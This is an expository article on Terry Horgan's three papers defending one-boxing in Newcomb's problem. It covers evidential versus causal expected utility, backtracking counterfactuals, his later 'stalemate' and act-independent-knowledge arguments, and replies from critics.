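# Terry Horgan's defense of one-boxing in Newcomb's problem

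## Newcomb's problem and the two ways of calculating what to do

Terence (Terry) Horgan, born in 1948, is an American philosopher known mainly for his work in the philosophy of mind and in metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and whether they can be true. He earned a BA at Stanford in 1970 and a PhD at the University of Michigan in 1974. He wrote his dissertation, on the mind–body problem, under Jaegwon Kim. He taught at Michigan and Memphis before moving in 2002 to the University of Arizona, where he is now professor emeritus. Since 1981 he has also written on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choosing between boxes whose contents depend on an earlier prediction of the choice.

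Horgan developed his position in three papers. "Counterfactuals and Newcomb's Problem" appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 1981. "Newcomb's Problem: A Stalemate" appeared in 1985 in *Paradoxes of Rationality and Cooperation*, an anthology edited by Richmond Campbell and Lanning Sowden that also reprinted the 1981 paper. "Newcomb's Problem Revisited" appeared in the *Harvard Review of Philosophy* in 2015. The three papers, with additions to the last, are the opening chapters of Horgan's book *Essays on Paradoxes*, which went on sale in December 2016 but is dated 2017, so citations vary between the two years. He remained sympathetic to one-boxing throughout, but his argument changed, and he came to hold that the standards of practical rationality themselves conflict in this case.

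### The problem

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore Radiation Laboratories in California, devised the puzzle. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it in 1963 and published it in 1969 in "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice".

A chooser faces two boxes. Box 1 visibly holds $1,000, and box 2 is opaque. The chooser may take only box 2 (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A being with a superb record of predicting people's choices in this situation has already predicted what the chooser will do. It put $1 million in box 2 if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The chooser knows all this, including that the being will not touch the boxes again.

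| | The being predicted one-boxing, so box 2 holds $1 million | The being predicted two-boxing, so box 2 is empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick ruled out randomizing as a way around the prediction by stipulating that the being leaves box 2 empty if it foresees that the chooser will toss a coin. Neither box showed its contents in his version, as Schmidtz and Wright point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, but a visible $1,000 makes the story easier to follow without changing its structure. Nozick also gave no figure for the being's accuracy and wrote only that the chooser has enormous confidence in its predictions. Later writers supply a figure such as 90% or 99%, or consider the limit case, in which the chooser is certain that the being has predicted correctly.

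### Two principles of choice

The table supports two arguments. The first compares the two choices within each column. If box 2 is full, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If box 2 is empty, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more either way, and the choice cannot change whether box 2 is full. This argument uses the dominance principle, which says that one should choose an act that does better in every state of the world, provided the act does not influence the state. Nozick's argument, which the philosopher of religion William Lane Craig restates, also includes an onlooker who can see into box 2 and who, whatever he sees there, hopes that the chooser will take both boxes.

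The second argument starts from the being's record of predictions. Nearly everyone who takes only box 2 finds $1 million in it, and nearly everyone who takes both boxes finds box 2 empty. If each payoff is weighted by its probability given the act, one-boxing has a far higher expected payoff. The principle of maximising expected utility therefore recommends one-boxing, contrary to the first argument.

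The dominance argument may depend on how the table is drawn. Schmidtz and Wright redraw it with columns for "the being is right" and "the being is wrong". One-boxing now pays $1,000,000 or $0, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither act is better in both columns. So dominance needs a rule for which columns count. A natural rule would admit only states whose probability is the same whichever act one performs. That would rule out the first table, since box 2 is much more likely to be full given one-boxing than given two-boxing, and the conflict would be resolved in favour of one-boxing.

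Nozick rejected this rule because of a different case. Joe knows that his father is either Stu or Tom. Stu died of a heritable disease, and the genes behind it also incline people towards academic work. Joe would rather be an academic than an athlete, but choosing athletics would make it less likely, on the evidence, that he is Stu's son and will fall ill. Nozick thought it would be wild for Joe to give up the career he prefers for that reason, because nothing he does now can change who his father was. On this view, dominance reasoning holds as long as the act does not *influence* the state, even if the two are statistically linked. In Newcomb's problem the act is linked to the state but does not influence it, so the first table and the argument for two-boxing both stand.

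The case of Joe persuades most people more easily than the case of the boxes does. Nozick reported that people divide almost evenly over Newcomb's problem, and that each half thinks the other half silly. *Newcomb's Problem*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a recent collection on the subject, reports that only about 55% of the professional philosophers surveyed by David Bourget and David Chalmers (2014) took a side. Of those, about 40% were for one box and about 60% for two.

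### Weighing outcomes by evidence

The second argument has an exact form, which comes from Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, writes it in this way. Let A be an act, let S₁, S₂ and so on be its possible outcomes, and let D(S) be how desirable an outcome is. Then the evidential expected utility of A is

V(A) = Σᵢ prob(Sᵢ | A) × D(Sᵢ)

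Here prob(Sᵢ | A) is the probability of the outcome conditional on the act, that is, how likely the chooser should think the outcome on learning that he or she had performed A. Evidential decision theory tells the chooser to pick the act with the highest V. Suppose that the being is 99% accurate and that value is proportional to money. Then:

V(one-boxing) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

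V(two-boxing) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

These are also the averages that one-boxers and two-boxers would take home over a long run of such games.

V and dominance conflict even if the being predicts only very slightly better than a coin toss. If its accuracy is *a*, one-boxing has the value *a* × $1,000,000. Two-boxing has the value (1 − *a*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, since a two-boxer gets the $1,000 for certain and the million only when the being errs. One-boxing therefore has the higher value when 2*a* × $1,000,000 is greater than $1,001,000, which means when *a* is greater than 0.5005.

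David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gave a more general form of the result, which allows the being to be better at spotting one kind of chooser than the other. V favours one box when the average of the two accuracies exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. Suppose the being recognises 95% of two-boxers but only 10% of one-boxers. The average is 52.5%, and V still favours one box, by $100,000 to $51,000. If an extra thousand matters less to someone who is already rich, r changes and the threshold shifts slightly.

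Lewis used the low threshold to argue that the puzzle does not depend on science fiction, and that ordinary prisoners' dilemmas are already Newcomb problems. In his version of the prisoners' dilemma, each of two people may take $1,000, and each receives $1 million if and only if the other leaves his $1,000 alone. Each person's choice takes the place of the being's prediction about the other. Neither can forecast the other's choice with superhuman accuracy, but if they think even a little alike, their choices may well match more than 50.05% of the time.

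The phrase "99% accurate" is ambiguous. The V calculation requires the probability that the being predicted one-boxing, given that the chooser one-boxes, and likewise for two-boxing. A track record may supply only the converse, the probability that people one-box given that the being predicted it. Schmidtz and Wright credit Isaac Levi with proving that the second probability does not determine the first. For example, if 99 people in 100 choose one box, a being that predicts one-boxing for everybody is right 99% of the time. Yet its record gives a two-boxer no reason to expect an empty box, and two-boxing would then be the better choice by the V calculation. The usual statement of the problem, and the calculation above, assume that the being is reliable about each kind of chooser.

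### Weighing outcomes by what would happen

Defenders of two-boxing did not want to give up expected utility. They wanted to compute it differently. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981), a paper that first appeared in 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper start from the thought that a person facing a serious decision should ask, about each act, what would happen if he performed it. The answers are counterfactuals, conditionals of the form "if I were to do A, then S would obtain". Gibbard and Harper put the probability of that conditional where Jeffrey had put a conditional probability. With A □→ S as shorthand for the conditional, the formula becomes

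U(A) = Σᵢ prob(A □→ Sᵢ) × D(Sᵢ)

This is one version of causal decision theory, the view that one should choose the act expected to bring about the best results. V and U agree in many everyday decisions, since an act is usually evidence for a result because it tends to produce that result. They differ in Joe's case and in Newcomb's problem.

To apply U one needs the probability of "if I were to one-box, box 2 would be full" and of "if I were to two-box, box 2 would be full". Gibbard and Harper define a state as causally independent of a choice between two acts when the state would obtain given the one act if and only if it would obtain given the other. The million is in place, or not, before the choice arises. They infer that the state of box 2 is independent in this sense, so the two conditionals are true together or false together and must have the same probability. Call it *p*. Then:

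U(one-boxing) = *p* × $1,000,000

U(two-boxing) = *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than one-boxing, whatever *p* is. The being's accuracy affects *p* but not this difference. If the being is 99% accurate, a chooser who thinks he is equally likely to perform either act should set *p* at 0.5, which gives expected payoffs of $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing. If he is nearly certain that he will one-box, he sets *p* near 0.99, and the payoffs are about $990,000 and $991,000. If he is nearly certain that he will two-box, they are about $10,000 and $11,000.

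V's two figures both appear here too, but for different choosers: $990,000 is the expected payoff for a person who expects to one-box, and $11,000 for a person who expects to two-box. V compares these two payoffs, whereas U compares the two acts for a single chooser with a single opinion about what is in box 2. Much of the dispute is over which comparison a person who is still deciding ought to make.

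The result depends on the chooser being quite sure that the choice has no influence on box 2. Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no causal effect on box 2, but only one if they could not rule out an effect. Let *q* be the probability that the choice controls whether box 2 is full. One-boxing then adds an expected *q* × $1,000,000 and gives up $1,000, so it has the higher expected payoff when *q* exceeds one in a thousand. Some of the appeal of one-boxing may come from a lingering doubt of this size. Horgan's defence does not rely on this doubt, since he grants that the choice has no causal effect on box 2.

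Horgan questions the step that gave both conditionals the same probability *p*. Lewis would take the thousand however reliable the prediction, because "one thereby gets a thousand more than he would if he declined." His argument depends on how we read "would". If we suppose a different act and hold everything before it fixed, the contents of box 2 stay the same and Lewis is right. But in English we can also let the past vary to fit the supposition. *Two-boxing is irrational*, a paper defending one-boxing, gives the example of a man obsessive about his eight hours' sleep, who would have gone to bed at ten if he had got up at six. On this reading, "if I were to one-box, box 2 would be full" has a probability of 0.99, and "if I were to two-box, box 2 would be full" has a probability of 0.01. U is then $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same as V.

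Dorst reaches a similar result without starting from an ambiguity in English. Suppose that the being predicts correctly both in fact and in every nearby possible situation where the chooser faces the boxes. Then box 2 is full in the nearest situation where the chooser takes one box, and empty in the nearest where the chooser takes both. On Dorst's scale, where $1 million counts for 100 and $1,000 for 10, U is now 100 for one-boxing and 10 for two-boxing. He concludes that Gibbard and Harper's definition fails to capture causal independence, not that the choice causes the million to appear. Causal decision theorists would then be free to drop counterfactuals and state their theory another way.

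*Two-boxing is irrational* allows Gibbard and Harper a simpler reply, which is to stipulate that the "would" in their formula holds the past fixed. U yields two-boxing only on that reading, and the stipulation does not show that a chooser who wants the money should be guided by it. In his 1981 paper, Horgan argues that it is the wrong reading for Newcomb's problem.

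## The 1981 argument from backtracking counterfactuals

Horgan's 1981 paper builds on a theory of counterfactuals that David Lewis, a two-boxer, published in 1979 in "Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow" (reprinted in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*). On this theory, "If A had happened, B would have happened" is true when B happens in the possible worlds most like ours in which A happens. A possible world is a complete way things could have gone. Worlds can resemble each other in many respects, so likeness is vague, and context more or less settles which respects count. Horgan adopted this theory and disputed only which respects should count for someone facing the two boxes.

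### Two ways of supposing

Suppose someone strikes a match and it lights, and we ask what would have happened if it had not lit. On the standard resolution, the past stays as it was up to about that moment, so the person would still have struck the match. On the backtracking resolution, the past may change to fit the supposition, so it may be that nobody would have struck it.

Lewis's standard resolution keeps actual history until shortly before the supposed event, changes just enough to let the event happen, and then lets the laws of nature run on. There has to be a short transition period, because a match lying still a foot from the striking surface takes a moment to get there. Before that period, the past stays exactly as it was. If the laws are deterministic, so that the past fixes everything that follows, some small violation of law has to turn history onto its new course. Lewis accepts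 this "tiny miracle" to keep the earlier past intact. He thinks the standard resolution suits most contexts, but that some special ones call for backtracking. Awkward grammar often marks these, as in "for the match not to have lit, it would have had to be the case that nobody struck it".

Suppose someone takes only box 2 and finds $1 million, and we ask what would have happened if he had taken both boxes. On the standard resolution, a tiny, late change leads him to take both after the being has made its prediction. Box 2 is still full, so he gets $1,001,000 and the being is wrong. On the backtracking resolution, the being would have foreseen this choice too, so box 2 would have been empty. Horgan counted Newcomb's problem among the special contexts, though Lewis did not. In a passage quoted in *The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger 2019), Horgan explained that when we backtrack,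 a world where the being predicts correctly counts as closer to ours than a world that shares more of our exact history but contains a mistaken prediction.

### The argument in the limit case

Horgan's main contribution was an argument about which of the two readings a chooser should use. Craig (1987) describes it in some detail in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*. For the limit case, the argument runs roughly as follows.

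1. A chooser should perform the act with the higher U, the expected utility that Gibbard and Harper compute from the probabilities of counterfactuals.
2. Those counterfactuals are vague, so the chooser has to settle on a resolution before computing U.
3. On the backtracking resolution, he would get $1,000 by taking both boxes and $1 million by taking only box 2. U favours one-boxing.
4. On the standard resolution, he would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whatever box 2 contains. U favours two-boxing.
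5. The chooser is certain that the being has predicted correctly, and this certainty does not rest on any belief about which act he will perform.
6. On the standard resolution, one of the two acts leads to a world where the being erred. If box 2 is full, that act is two-boxing. If box 2 is empty, it is one-boxing. Either way, the chooser is certain that this world is not the actual one.
7. In deciding what to do, one should disregard worlds that one is certain, on such grounds, are not actual.
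8. So the chooser should use the backtracking resolution, and should take only box 2.

Both sides accept steps 3 and 4 once they have distinguished the readings. The argument depends mainly on step 7, which is a claim about how to deliberate and contains no counterfactual, so it can support one resolution without assuming it. Horgan thought that two-boxers had nothing comparable. When they appeal to dominance and say that two-boxing "would" bring $1,000 more, they are already using the word in its standard sense. Craig finds this asymmetry decisive, but by 1985 Horgan had conceded that a two-boxer could consistently reject step 7.

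Horgan also described the link between act and box as *logical* in the limit case. He granted that the state of box 2 does not depend causally on the act, but said that this logical dependence seems to take precedence. The dependence is relative to what the chooser knows, since one can suppose without contradiction that a two-boxer finds box 2 full. "I take both boxes", "the being's prediction was correct" and the rule for filling the boxes together entail that box 2 is empty. If "I take only box 2" replaces the first premise, they entail that it is full.

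A two-boxer can object that this entailment also holds in reverse. One can also deduce the act from the contents of box 2 and the being's correctness, but that gives no reason to think that the contents control the act. Entailment alone therefore does not show that the chooser should treat the contents as depending on what he does. Horgan still needs step 7, or something like it, to explain why the deduction from act to contents should guide the choice.

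The limit case also differs from one in which the being *could not* err. Craig is interested in a predictor who is God, and many theists hold that God's foreknowledge is necessarily infallible. No possible world then contains a mistaken prediction, so even under the standard resolution the opaque box would be empty if the chooser took both, and there is nothing left to argue about. In Horgan's limit case, the chooser is certain only that the being has not in fact erred. Worlds where it errs remain possible, and Lewis, Gibbard and Harper would still have him take both boxes.

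### A being that is sometimes wrong

Horgan extended the argument to a being that is very reliable but not infallible. The chooser is then virtually certain that the prediction is correct, and can regard worlds where the being errs as too unlikely to guide the decision. This extension is less secure than the original argument, because expected utility theory does not normally ignore an outcome with a probability of 1%, and people insure their houses against less likely events. But Horgan can give these worlds their small weight and still use the backtracking resolution.

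One way to do so is to hold fixed whether the being is right, where the standard resolution holds fixed whether box 2 is full. Let *c* be the probability that the being is right. "If I were to one-box, box 2 would be full" is then true exactly when the being is right, and "if I were to two-box, box 2 would be full" is true exactly when it is wrong. Gibbard and Harper's formula gives:

U(one-boxing) = *c* × $1,000,000

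U(two-boxing) = *c* × $1,000 + (1 − *c*) × $1,001,000

When *c* is 0.99, these come to $990,000 and $11,000, the same values that V gives. Craig compares Horgan's reasoning to a proposal by the political scientist John Ferejohn, who preferred the version of the table with "right" and "wrong" as its columns. The backtracking resolution gives a reason for drawing the table that way.

The figures for U and V agree only because the being is equally good at recognising one-boxers and two-boxers, so Horgan had not simply reinvented evidential decision theory in the vocabulary of its rival. If the being instead recognises 95% of two-boxers but only 10% of one-boxers, V still favours one-boxing, but the probability *c* that the being is right depends on what the chooser expects to do. If he is 90% sure that he will one-box, *c* is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.95, or 0.185, and backtracking U favours two-boxing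 by $816,000 to $185,000. If he is 90% sure that he will two-box, *c* is 0.865, and U favours one-boxing by $865,000 to $136,000.

Step 5 of Horgan's argument excludes this being, because the chooser cannot be confident that its prediction is right without first forming a view about his own act. The argument also gives no clear guidance about a being that is right 60% of the time, because a chooser who thinks error that likely has no ground for treating worlds with errors as irrelevant. Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box in that case, since the break-even point is 50.05%. So the 1981 argument supports one-boxing in a narrower range of cases than evidential decision theory does, and for a different reason.

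### The smoking case

The best-known difficulty for evidential decision theory comes from cases like Joe's choice of career, in which one hidden factor causes both an act and a bad outcome. Suppose that a gene makes people want to smoke and separately gives them lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. A woman who enjoys smoking is deciding whether to quit. Quitting would be good evidence that she lacks the gene but would not remove it, and most people think that she should smoke. Gibbard and Harper used a similar example, in which King Solomon wonders whether to refrain from adultery because uncharismatic kings tend both to commit adultery and to face revolts. They thought that Newcomb's problem had the same structure, and concluded that one should take both boxes.

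The implication of Horgan's 1981 argument for the smoker has to be inferred, and it depends on the numbers. Suppose first that 20% of smokers and 10% of abstainers have the gene, and that avoiding cancer is worth $1 million to her and smoking is worth $1,000. Under evidential decision theory, abstaining has an expected value of $900,000 and smoking $801,000, so she should abstain. But she can't be nearly certain that her choice will match her genes, because many smokers lack the gene and some abstainers have it. Step 5 therefore has no counterpart in her case, so the argument gives her no grounds for backtracking reasoning, and she can smoke.

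Suppose that 99% of smokers have the gene and 99% of abstainers lack it. Defenders of evidential decision theory often reply that the gene works through a craving, which the woman can notice before she decides. Once she takes the craving into account, her choice is no further evidence about her genes, so smoking is permissible even under evidential decision theory. This reply would also work for Horgan, since the 99% figure would no longer apply to her.

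If the figure still holds for people who have examined their cravings and thought the decision through, the reply fails. She is then virtually certain that her choice will match her genes, whatever she expects to do. Each step of the argument carries over, and it follows that she should abstain. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to reject step 7. A one-boxer could answer that our confidence about the smoker comes from familiar, weak correlations, and that nobody has much experience of genes that correlate this closely with considered decisions. That seems a fair point about the intuition, but Horgan must still accept that she should abstain in the extreme case unless he can find a relevant difference between a gene and a predictor.

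### Whether backtracking should guide a choice

Many causal decision theorists would grant that the backtracking conditionals are true on their own reading, but deny that they matter. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, gives the example of two people on top of a building with no safety net below. One says that if the other were to jump, she would die. The other replies that she has no death wish, so if she were to jump, there would be a net. Neither has said anything false, because the first conditional is about what jumping would cause and the second is about what would have led up to it. Only the first is useful to someone deciding whether to jump, and Gallow thinks causal decision theory needs conditionals of that kind.

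On Horgan's argument, the woman should not act on the second conditional. She can see that there is no net, and she knows this without relying on any belief about whether she will jump. But her confidence that she would never jump without a net depends on what she believes about her own conduct. Under step 7, she should therefore hold fixed that there is no net. In Newcomb's problem, the chooser cannot see into box 2, but he does know on independent grounds that the prediction matches the act. The example shows that backtracking can be a disastrous guide to action, but Horgan never claimed that it was a good one in general.

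The standard resolution can also mislead. Gallow adapts a case from Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory. A bettor is certain that the laws of nature are deterministic and that nothing ever violates them. Bet A pays $10 if he is right and nothing if he is wrong. Bet B pays $1 if he is right and $11 if he is wrong. Bet A is plainly better. Yet on Lewis's resolution, if the bettor takes A, then had he taken B, a small miracle would have occurred and he would have won $11. If he takes B, then had he taken A, a small miracle would have occurred and he would have won nothing. So U is higher for B, whichever bet he expects to take.

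The problem is that the calculation gives weight to a world that the bettor knows is not actual. Horgan makes the same complaint in step 6. But a causal theorist can fix this without endorsing one-boxing. Gallow proposes an account of counterfactuals on which a different choice would have required neither a miracle nor a different beginning of the universe. The account still holds fixed whatever the act does not causally influence, including the contents of box 2. So Ahmed's case counts against Lewis's version of the standard resolution more than against two-boxing.

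Other one-boxers say that the two-boxer's conditionals are the irrelevant ones. Viger and colleagues cite Michael Dummett, who allowed that someone who has taken one box may say afterwards that he would have got more by taking both. Dummett regarded this as a point about how English speakers use counterfactuals. He thought that a person who has yet to choose would be a fool to ignore how likely two-boxing is to leave him with only $1,000.

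*Two-boxing is irrational* develops the thought with the example of a businessman whose only wish is to make more than his rival would have made in his place. He believes that the rival would have made $1 million, so his odd wish gives him an ordinary aim he can act on, which is to make more than $1 million. A committed two-boxer wants to get more than he would have got by one-boxing. He believes that box 2 is empty, so his corresponding ordinary aim is to get more than nothing, and he must admit that he will almost certainly achieve that if he one-boxes. The paper concludes that he has no aim that justifies taking both boxes. The argument works even if "would" has its standard sense throughout, so it does not need Horgan's resolution. A two-boxer will reply that getting more than the alternative would have yielded is a good aim on its own. Lewis seems to have thought so, since he said that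 two-boxers are convinced by counterfactuals and one-boxers by plain conditionals about what will happen if they take one box or both.

Carlson (1998) reports in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem* that John Martin Fischer made a bolder claim, that two-boxers can accept the backtracking conditionals as true and still use the dominance argument. Carlson called the reasoning ingenious but argued that it fails. Fischer answered in 2001 that free choice has to work within the actual past, which suggests comparing the two acts given whatever box 2 actually contains. Viger and colleagues object that he is again treating the choice and the prediction as independent. Suppose that box 2 is full, and that it would have been empty had the chooser taken both. Then taking both would not have given him $1,001,000. The dominance argument depends on that figure, so Fischer's two-boxer has to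 explain why it should count after agreeing that two-boxing would not produce it.

### Two later routes to backtracking

Horgan infers which resolution to use from what the chooser knows, whereas Dorst starts by asking what the being's reliability consists in. Dorst thinks a chooser cannot reasonably be very confident that the being has predicted him correctly while believing that it errs in many of the nearby worlds where he faces this choice, since for all he knows, he is in one of those worlds. He therefore assumes that the being is right across nearby worlds. Given that assumption, Gibbard and Harper's claim that the contents would be the same whichever choice he made leads to a contradiction. In the nearest world where the chooser takes both boxes, the being would have to have predicted both one-boxing and two-boxing.

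Dorst uses a trip to the zoo to explain how the contents of box 2 can vary with the act without the act causing anything in the past. Suppose that today is someone's only chance to go. It was true a year ago that she was one year away from going to the zoo only if she goes today. That past truth depends on her choice, yet she causes nothing to happen last year. So counterfactual dependence does not always indicate causation, and Dorst rejects Gibbard and Harper's definition for this reason.

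The example refutes the definition, but it gives weaker support to the claim that the money in box 2 varies with the choice. "A year ago she was a year away from going" is partly about today, whereas "yesterday there was $1 million in box 2" is entirely about yesterday. Lewis's recipe keeps the past fixed only for statements that are entirely about the past, so he could accept Dorst's verdict on the zoo and still deny that the money varies with the choice. He could also reject the inference from confidence to a claim about nearby worlds. A being may be right in nearly all the worlds where the chooser faces the boxes and wrong in the very few where a tiny miracle changes the chooser's mind at the last moment. On the standard resolution, those few are the closest. Dorst's argument therefore depends on which worlds count as nearby, which Horgan tries to answer in step 7.

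Viger and colleagues base the backtracking conditionals on the chooser's psychology. They assume that the being's success is no accident and that it picks up on signs of how a person will decide. A rational person's beliefs, desires and decisions are consistent over time, so her state of mind is a common cause of the prediction and the choice. Lewis's tiny miracle would turn a committed one-boxer into a two-boxer at the last instant, and they argue that this would make her choice inconsistent with her own history and so irrational. Instead, supposing that she takes both boxes should mean supposing that she was a different sort of chooser all along, in which case the being would have left box 2 empty.

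They compare the decision to a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the ball has left the club, so it cannot affect the shot. A golfer with a sore shoulder might therefore reason that she should swing hard and then stop, since stopping spares her shoulder whether she has hit the ball well or badly. But a golfer who means to stop does not swing properly, and she will keep hitting bad shots. In the same way, they say, a player who means to take both boxes in the end will already have revealed that intention to the being.

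This explains why it pays to be a committed one-boxer before the prediction, which a causal decision theorist can accept. But it may not settle what to do once the being has filled the boxes. Unlike a golfer in mid-swing, the chooser has as long as he likes to reconsider. The authors answer that the decision is one extended process and that the being also foresees late changes of mind. Their claim that a last-minute switch would be irrational is harder to defend. People often change their minds for what they take to be good reasons, and the dispute is about whether the case for two-boxing is a good reason to switch.

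One advantage of the appeal to coherence over Horgan's argument is that it offers a way to distinguish the being from the smoking gene, because the being's prediction follows the chooser's reasoning, while the gene may produce a craving that bypasses it. Viger and colleagues also describe a case in which the player falls ill after the interview and a friend plays in her place. Nobody predicted the friend's choice, her state of mind had no influence on box 2, and she has no grounds for confidence that its contents match what she will do, so under both arguments, she may take both boxes.

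## From stalemate to a conflict within practical reason

By 1985 Horgan no longer claimed that his case for one-boxing could refute a consistent two-boxer. "Newcomb's Problem: A Stalemate" still draws on Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, but it also states each side's case in terms of power, meaning which outcomes are open to the chooser. Thiago Coelho, a critic who thinks one-boxing is irrational, quotes both versions in a 2025 blog post.

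### Two notions of power

Both arguments concern the limit case. The two-boxer reasons from the contents of box 2. If it is full, the chooser has the power to get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes or $1 million by taking only box 2. If it is empty, he has the power to get $1,000 by taking both or nothing by taking only box 2. He does not know which situation he is in, but in either one he can achieve a better outcome by taking both boxes, so he ought to take both.

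The one-boxer starts from the premise that the being has predicted correctly. He therefore knows that he will either take both boxes and get $1,000 or take only box 2 and get $1 million. He can deduce this from facts that "say nothing about which act I shall perform". He infers that he lacks the power to falsify the prediction, though he still has the power to perform either act. So he has the power to take both boxes and get $1,000 or to take only box 2 and get $1 million, but he cannot get $1,001,000 or nothing. He concludes that he ought to take only box 2.

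| | Held fixed | Outcomes in the chooser's power if box 2 is full | Outcomes in the chooser's power if box 2 is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-boxer's notion of power | The contents of box 2 | $1,001,000 by two-boxing, $1,000,000 by one-boxing | $1,000 by two-boxing, $0 by one-boxing |
| One-boxer's notion of power | The being's correctness | $1,000 by two-boxing, $1,000,000 by one-boxing | $1,000 by two-boxing, $1,000,000 by one-boxing |

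The two-boxer relies on his own notion of power when he infers "I have the power to take both boxes and get $1,001,000" from "box 2 is full". The inference is valid if a person's powers depend on everything that his act cannot causally affect. But the chooser is certain that he will not get $1,001,000, and a one-boxer sees no point in counting that outcome as open to the chooser.

The one-boxer relies on his notion of power when he moves from "I know that my act will match the prediction" to "I lack the power to falsify the prediction". Some inferences of this kind are sound. A witness knows that a perfect stenographer's transcript will match her testimony, and she cannot make it wrong by saying something different, because the stenographer writes down whatever she says. The being, however, made its prediction before the chooser acted. A two-boxer will say that the chooser could falsify the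 prediction and merely knows that he won't. Each side needs its own notion to justify the step that the other rejects, and Horgan saw no way out of the stalemate.

### The condemned prisoner

Horgan ended the 1985 paper with a story meant to make the one-boxer's notion of power more vivid. A hungry prisoner is due to die tomorrow. Box 1 contains a delicious meal, which he may eat at once if he takes both boxes. If the being predicted that he would take only box 2, it put a note in that box that will cause the authorities to free him. If it predicted that he would take both, it left box 2 empty. The prisoner knows all this and is certain that the prediction is correct.

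If he takes both boxes, he does so knowing that he will die. Horgan thought anyone in this position would be strongly inclined to feel he could choose his own fate, even though his choice has no causal influence on the note. He asked two-boxers whether they would really choose to die "just to prove you mean business". He guessed that most would "swallow hard and choose one box", then grumble about having missed a good meal when their release was already settled.

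The story shows that someone can clearly understand that their choice causes nothing and still feel that their fate is in their hands, but it does not show that the feeling is accurate. Replacing the money with a meal and a life leaves both arguments unchanged, so a two-boxer who was right about the money is also right about the meal. Coelho similarly replies that making a correct choice frightening does not make it wrong.

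Higher stakes also make the intuition harder to interpret. If the prisoner values his life a million times as much as the meal, even a causal decision theorist should leave the meal once he thinks there is more than a one-in-a-million chance that his choice affects the note. The story rules out any such effect, but readers imagining their own execution may still doubt this. But Nozick's onlooker can pull the intuition toward taking the meal. A friendly guard who can see into box 2 would hope that the prisoner takes the meal either way, so that he eats before he goes free if the note is there, and at least gets a last good meal if it isn't.

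### One-boxing without counterfactuals

In "Newcomb's Problem Revisited" (2015), Horgan dropped counterfactuals and relied on act-independent knowledge, which is knowledge that does not depend on any evidence the chooser may have about which act he will perform. The chooser has act-independent knowledge that box 1 holds $1,000, because he can see the money. If his only reason for believing that box 2 is full is that he expects to one-box, that belief is not act-independent.

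The notion was already present in the 1981 argument, where it helped to determine which counterfactuals the chooser should use. In 2015 it supports one-boxing directly. For the limit case, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. The chooser has act-independent knowledge that he will act in the manner predicted.
2. He also knows how the being filled the boxes. So he has act-independent knowledge that he will either take both boxes and get $1,000 or take only box 2 and get $1 million.
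3. In deciding, he may disregard outcomes that he knows, in this act-independent way, will not happen.
4. Of the outcomes that remain, $1 million is better than $1,000.
5. So he may reasonably take only box 2.

In the ordinary case, the chooser has act-independent knowledge only that he will *very probably* act as predicted, so he gives very little weight to the outcomes in which the being errs instead of disregarding them. Neither version involves what would have happened if he had acted differently, so he need not choose between the standard and backtracking resolutions.

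Step 3 permits the chooser to disregard those outcomes, but Horgan could not show that rationality *requires* it. The two-boxer has act-independent knowledge too. He knows, without relying on any evidence about what he will do, that the two boxes together contain $1,000 more than box 2 alone. The notion of act-independent knowledge therefore explains how one-boxing can be reasonable, but it does not show what is wrong with two-boxing.

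### Whether anyone can know that the prediction will match

Coelho thinks that Horgan understood the essence of Newcomb's problem better than others, but he argues that the first premise can never be true. To know that he will act as predicted, a chooser must know which act the being predicted and that he will perform it. The latter is knowledge of his own act, so his conclusion is not act-independent. Coelho infers that nobody can rationally believe he is facing Newcomb's problem, and that anyone who does believe it should revise his beliefs until he no longer does.

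But one can know that two things match without knowing what either is. Someone who buys two copies of today's newspaper knows, before opening either, that their crosswords are the same. Suppose the being has correctly predicted 1,000 people, many of whom took one box and many of whom took both. That record is direct evidence that it has predicted the next chooser correctly, whether he goes on to take one box or both.

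Coelho anticipates part of this reply. He allows that a law or mechanism linking the causes of the prediction to the causes of the act might support the belief that the prediction and the act match, but he thinks it leads to a dilemma. If the mechanism bypasses the chooser's deliberation, the chooser has no real decision to make. If it leaves the outcome to that deliberation, the chooser can no longer know that the prediction will match his act once he takes into account that he is still deliberating.

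The second half of the dilemma seems mistaken, because the being may predict people's choices by working out how they will deliberate. The people in its record were deliberating too, and it still predicted their choices. Similarly, an accountant about to add a long column of figures can be confident that her total will match the one an equally careful colleague reached yesterday, but she still has to do the addition, and her total still depends on how she does it.

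A track record can support the premise only if it includes enough two-boxers and the chooser has no reason to think himself unlike the people in it. If almost everyone in the record took one box, it is weak evidence of the being's accuracy with two-boxers. The chooser's confidence in a match would then depend on his expecting to one-box, and so would not be act-independent. Even a suitable record cannot justify certainty if it is finite. If the chooser began by treating every level of accuracy as equally likely, then after 1,000 correct predictions he should still put the chance of an error next time at about one in a thousand. So the reply works for the ordinary case, but in the limit case, where Horgan's argument is strongest, Horgan has to stipulate that the chooser is certain.

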